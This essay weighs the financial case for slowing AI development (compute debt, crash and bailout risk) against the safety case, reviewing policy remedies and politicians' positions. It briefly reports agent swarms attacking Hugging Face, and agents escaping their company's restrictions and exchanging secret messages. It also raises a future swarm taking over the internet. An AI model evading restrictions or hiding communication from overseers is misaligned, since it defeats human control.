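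Investors would react before the limit took effect. If Congress announced a limit for 2028, lenders could refuse to refinance a data center in 2027, and a developer could fail before the law had slowed anything. The November fall suggests this could happen quickly, though fears about construction explain only part of that fall. Acting early reduces future debts but not existing ones, which were very large by late 2026.

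Pausing later could also be cheaper if sales grow faster than committed payments. A developer with revenue of 200 and payments of 110 could pause far more easily than one with revenue of 100 and payments of 80. But in 2026 Anthropic responded to rapid growth by ordering more compute, and its rivals would probably do the same. Revenue growth is likely to make a pause more affordable only if something stops developers from committing the new revenue in advance.

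A government could start by requiring every new large compute contract to let the developer defer payments during an official pause. This rule wouldn't slow anything down when it took effect, so it should frighten investors much less than a limit on training. Suppliers would charge for the added risk, which would make compute somewhat more expensive. SpaceX has already accepted a more drastic term, the 90-day exit clause in its contract with Anthropic. But if Anthropic left, SpaceX could rent the capacity to someone else or use it to train Grok, and it might not be able to do either during an industry-wide pause.

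## How the financial argument relates to the safety argument

A contract clause that lets developers defer payments during a pause is useful only if there is a good reason to pause. The safety argument and the financial argument are different reasons to pause, but they are easy to confuse because both lead to the same recommendation.

### Both arguments, step by step

The safety argument goes roughly like this:

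1. If development continues at its present pace, AI systems will soon become much more capable.
2. Such systems could cause severe harm unless people can control them reliably.
3. At the present pace, reliable methods of control won't be ready in time.
4. A slower pace would give researchers and governments time to prepare, and they would use it well.
5. The harm this prevents would outweigh the costs, such as delayed benefits and a smaller lead over less careful developers.
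6. So AI development should slow down.

Amodei used to reject the claim that people would make good use of the time gained by slowing down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

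The financial argument has a similar shape:

1. Developers have promised to pay for far more compute than their present sales can cover.
2. Sales or funding may well fall short, and a large developer could then fail.
3. Its failure would hurt people who never chose the risk, or the fear of failure would make it careless with dangerous models.
4. Slowing AI development would reduce this harm, and would do so better than other remedies.
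5. The harm this prevents would outweigh the costs.
6. So AI development should slow down.

The weakest step in the financial argument is the claim that slowing AI would reduce the financial harm, because a limit on development can itself bankrupt a developer. Regulators also have more direct ways to protect lenders and pensioners.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) makes the financial case in detail without concluding that AI should slow down. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. He fears that the industry's circular deals and opaque debt could lead to a crash like that of 2008. But he counts less AI research among the harms of a crash, and he wants the government to keep funding it afterward so that work on medicine and weather forecasting can continue. He also suggests that public laboratories buy bankrupt data centers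 cheaply and run them as a public cloud.

### Two tests of independence

The safety argument does not depend on any developer running out of money, so it would still hold if every developer had as much spare cash as Google. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. He was talking about security, and more money would not have addressed his concern.

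Healthy finances might strengthen the safety argument. The essay *Stop AI now* warns that stopping gets harder every day, partly because "AI companies get richer". Solvent companies would also face pressure to keep releasing better models. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) says developers need to do so to justify their valuations, and that companies plan to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years.

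Suppose everyone knew that AI could never cause severe harm. The safety argument would fail, and so would part of the financial argument. Risk-shifting, for example, would no longer be a reason to slow AI down, because rushing the release of a safe product does little damage. Bankruptcies could still hurt banks and pension funds, which would be a good reason for stricter financial rules but a poor reason to delay a safe and useful technology.

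| Reason to worry | If every developer were solvent | If AI were known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of advanced AI | Remains | Disappears |
| A bankruptcy could damage the economy | Disappears | Remains |
| A developer near bankruptcy could be careless with dangerous models | Disappears, though competition could still make it careless | Disappears |

### Forecasts that point in opposite directions

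The plateau version of the financial argument depends on AI disappointing its investors, while the safety argument depends on AI becoming very powerful. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reduces the safety argument to the claims that AI will transform the world and that this has a real chance of causing human extinction. Because the first claim matters most for investors, the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety has mostly been optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares. Some recommend options that pay off if the stock market rises rapidly.

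A person can worry about both a lasting plateau in AI progress and uninterrupted rapid progress, as Yoshua Bengio does, because each could have a substantial chance. But the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, whether the person is addressing bankers or Congress. Someone who gives a lasting plateau before 2030 a 70% chance can give uninterrupted rapid progress at most 30%.

This conflict mostly goes away if AI companies can fail even if AI progress doesn't plateau. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that investors have made bets that can't all succeed. Some data centers will make money only if a few countries supply computing to the rest of the world, while others depend on every country wanting its own. If model developers capture most of the revenue, companies that build products on their models will suffer. So some investors would lose heavily even if AI transformed the economy,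 and their losses could frighten the rest.

In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a bubble would mean large language models are not a quick path to artificial general intelligence, because if they were, there would be no bubble. But he also explains how a transformative technology could leave its makers poor, because cheap open models limit what the leading developers can charge. The same could happen with general intelligence, so a bubble would not rule out a quick path to it.

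Leicht seems to be right about this. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026 while AI models were still improving. Someone who believes the safety argument can therefore warn, without contradicting themselves, that companies have borrowed too much or made incompatible bets. They would have more trouble explaining how AI could soon stall and also get out of control.

### Slowing down "either way"

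An advocate could try to turn the two forecasts into a single argument:

1. AI will either succeed or stall.
2. If it succeeds, it will be dangerous, and slowing down would reduce the danger.
3. If it stalls, there will be a crash, and slowing down now would make the crash smaller.
4. So AI development should slow down either way.

The argument is valid, and it has the advantage of not depending on which forecast is right. But it assumes that financial success means danger, which leaves out the case where AI companies earn enough to cover their costs and people keep AI under control. In that case, slowing down would do harm and bring little benefit. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. If a two-year slowdown delayed a cure by two years, other families would suffer the same loss.

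The table uses invented numbers to show how much the third case matters. Positive values mean a two-year slowdown does more good than harm.

| Outcome | Value of slowing down | Worried forecaster's probability | Optimistic forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and people can't control it | +100 | 20% | 5% |
| AI succeeds and people can control it | −20 | 50% | 65% |
| AI stalls | +5 | 30% | 30% |
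| Average value of slowing down | | +11.5 | −6.5 |

The two forecasters agree about the chance of a stall but disagree about whether to slow down. To change the optimist's mind, a slowdown would have to be worth about 27 in a stall, more than a quarter of its value when AI is out of control. A slowdown that came after developers had signed their compute contracts could have negative value in a stall.

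"Slow down" also means something different in each case. If models have stopped improving, limiting their improvement has no effect, and it would have helped more if developers had signed fewer contracts beforehand. If models are improving dangerously fast, regulators need good tests and the power to stop a training run.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes three ways to slow dangerous AI. Progress could slow across the board, for instance because funding declined. People and money could move to less risky projects. Or developers could halt certain kinds of work until they were confident it was safe. The risk of a crash is, at most, a reason to want less spending overall. The safety argument supports halting dangerous work more than it supports cutting overall spending. A general fall in spending might not stop that work, because the riskiest project could belong to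 the company with the most cash.

An early cap on new compute commitments would somewhat reduce both the financial risk and the safety risk, by limiting developers' future debts and the size of their training runs. But it would also restrict Google, which can afford its chips, and it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model on chips they already had.

### What each risk calls for

Ramzanali's financial remedies concentrate on hidden debt and circular deals. His main example of hidden debt is Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana. A separate company borrowed the money, backed by Meta's promise to buy its services, so the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Ramzanali wants Congress to require public disclosure of all data-center financing and to ban large loans that conceal where the money came from. If circular investments helped cause a crash, he would ban those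 too. He does not expect that ban to end investment in AI, because chip companies would then pay out more of their profits to shareholders, many of whom might put the money back into AI.

Amodei's November proposals have almost nothing in common with Ramzanali's. Amodei wants legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. None of these five principles deals with debt, and Ramzanali's eight headings do not include a limit on how capable AI may become.

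| Remedy | Effect on financial risk | Effect on safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of loans and compute payments | Investors notice trouble earlier | Almost none |
| Limits on lending and higher bank capital | Fewer bad loans, and banks can absorb more losses | Small, by making compute more expensive |
| Testing and licensing of models | None directly, though delays could reduce sales | Can stop a dangerous release |
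| Limits on training | Could cause failures unless suppliers defer payments | Gives researchers more time |
| Compulsory accident insurance | Pays some claims even if the developer is bankrupt | Encourages care if insurers inspect the work |
| Cash or flexible contracts to survive a pause | Makes failure less likely | Makes it easier for a developer to stop |

Compulsory insurance is the clearest existing proposal that addresses both the financial and safety risks, but it would cover a developer's accidents, not its unpaid compute bills. It would not protect lenders that financed the data centers a developer rents if that developer ran out of customers.

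Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and a law could require every frontier developer to hold a minimum reserve for that purpose. In late 2026, half a year of compute payments and other costs came to about $43 billion for Anthropic, which it could have paid without making any sales. The reserve would have to grow with the company's commitments, making huge contracts more expensive to sign. The reserve would also help protect lenders and leave managers with one less excuse for ignoring a bad test result.

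The two kinds of supervision could also share methods. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor can't judge whether a model is deceiving its testers, and an AI evaluator may know very little about leases, but they could exchange useful information. For example, an evaluator who knew that a developer would miss its payments if a release came two months late would have good reason to check the release more carefully.

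### Railways, telecoms and bailouts

A critic could object that if investors' losses were a good enough reason to slow a technology, the financial argument would have justified slowing many useful ones. Railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s, and so did telecom investors after 2000. By mid-2003, 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded in the boom no longer existed, according to Ramzanali. The Nasdaq fell 80% and took 15 years to return to its peak. Few people now think the government should have slowed the internet to prevent this.

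Defenders of the financial argument can reply that an AI crash would hurt the public far more. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. In the 2008 financial crisis, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes, and the government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases.

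The industry may want public money again. J.P. Morgan's analysts worked out how much of the AI buildout each source of private funding could cover, and labeled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

Many people who fear a bailout want Congress to rule one out in advance. Progressive House members urged Congress to do so in October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026). Watchdog groups made a similar demand in November as Nvidia's shares fell, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026). In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer also urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a bailout.

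But a government's promise to refuse bailouts may not be believable. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the US government's list of banks whose failure would threaten the financial system, yet the government stepped in when it failed in 2023. If governments can't be trusted to let large companies fail, it makes sense to limit how much those companies borrow.

This answers the objection well, but it supports limits on debt rather than limits on AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed new rules for the financial industry but did not try to slow progress in home construction.

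Slowing a technology for safety has more historical support. Grace lists human cloning, nuclear energy and genetic modification among the valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. Such caution can also be deadly. One of her examples is an American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year.

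### Bernie Sanders and the recession question

Senator Bernie Sanders comes close to joining the financial and safety arguments. On *The Diary of a CEO* podcast, an interviewer asked him whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that investors "should have thought about that before putting in massive amounts of money" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). He said they were funding a technology whose own makers say they don't know where it is going and that it could be very dangerous. He added "Reap what you sow" after accepting that the American economy depends heavily on AI.

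Sanders argued that investors who knowingly took a risk have no right to use their losses as a reason to let a dangerous technology continue. He did not give the companies' possible bankruptcy as a reason to slow AI down. His argument is a fair reply to a shareholder in OpenAI, but a much weaker one to an electrician who would lose her job in the resulting recession, since she did not choose to take the risk.

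Sanders's own case for a pause rests on safety. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) begins with more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet despite the company's restrictions and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has also taken up both issues. Ramzanali cites a January 2026 letter that she and others wrote to the Treasury Secretary about AI companies' debt. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September she supported a pause on advanced AI. But a politician can favor both stricter lending rules and a pause without thinking that one is a reason for the other.

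AI companies might have financial reasons to want a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that a pause would let overstretched developers recover and concentrate on profits, and could give them "a convenient public reason for a plateau". However, models were still improving rapidly when the article appeared that September. A company with flexible contracts might benefit from a pause if its rivals paused too, but a pause would hurt a developer with large fixed payments. The suspicion that companies have a financial motive could still hurt a safety proposal, whether or not it is correct.

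### Whether a crash would discredit safety advocates

Leicht thinks a market crash would badly damage AI safety policy even if AI kept advancing. Experts on advanced AI have earned much of their credibility by predicting faster progress than most people expected. If share prices collapsed, politicians might conclude that the experts had been wrong about everything. Leicht was writing when people were still asking whether GPT-5 had flopped. He thought safety policy had few political allies, because many on the right disliked regulation and many on the left didn't believe AI would be so powerful. Benjamin Todd had made a similar prediction in 2024.

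Armstrong expects much the same reaction. He thinks that after a crash, people would dismiss warnings about general intelligence as "puffery", funders would move on, and talented young people would avoid the field. But he also thinks there would be more time to prepare, because language models would have turned out not to lead to general intelligence.

Leicht and Armstrong disagree about how advocates should respond. Leicht recommends that people who made aggressive predictions keep quiet for a while and return when interest revives. In Leicht's view, explaining that they had only predicted technical progress, not share prices, might be accurate but would remind everyone of their earlier claims. Armstrong wants advocates to stay active by pointing to harm that AI already does, working with people who study its present-day ethics, and criticizing companies that used talk of danger as marketing.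 *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* instead raises the question of what people would do with a brief opportunity after an industry-wide crash, when investment had fallen sharply.

Silence seems a bad plan if such a window exists, because Congress could be deciding within weeks what to do about bankrupt developers and their models, without hearing from the people who know most about the dangers. Leicht's advice makes more sense for somebody whose main message was that AI companies would make investors rich.

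Safety advocates also had more allies by late 2026 than when Leicht wrote. Stan describes Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, calling for stronger oversight of AI at the same event. The fall in technology shares that November was a small test of Leicht's prediction, and it didn't stop members of Congress from proposing the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act at the start of December. But prices had partly recovered by then, and AI was still visibly improving. A crash that followed two years of disappointing models would be a much harder test.

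Advocates could protect their credibility by relying on events such as the Hugging Face attack instead of on what investors think AI is worth. The attack will still have happened even if Nvidia's shares fall by 80%. Predicting bankruptcies is a riskier way to argue for a slowdown, because the prediction will look foolish if the developers prosper, and many people will assume the danger is over if they fail.
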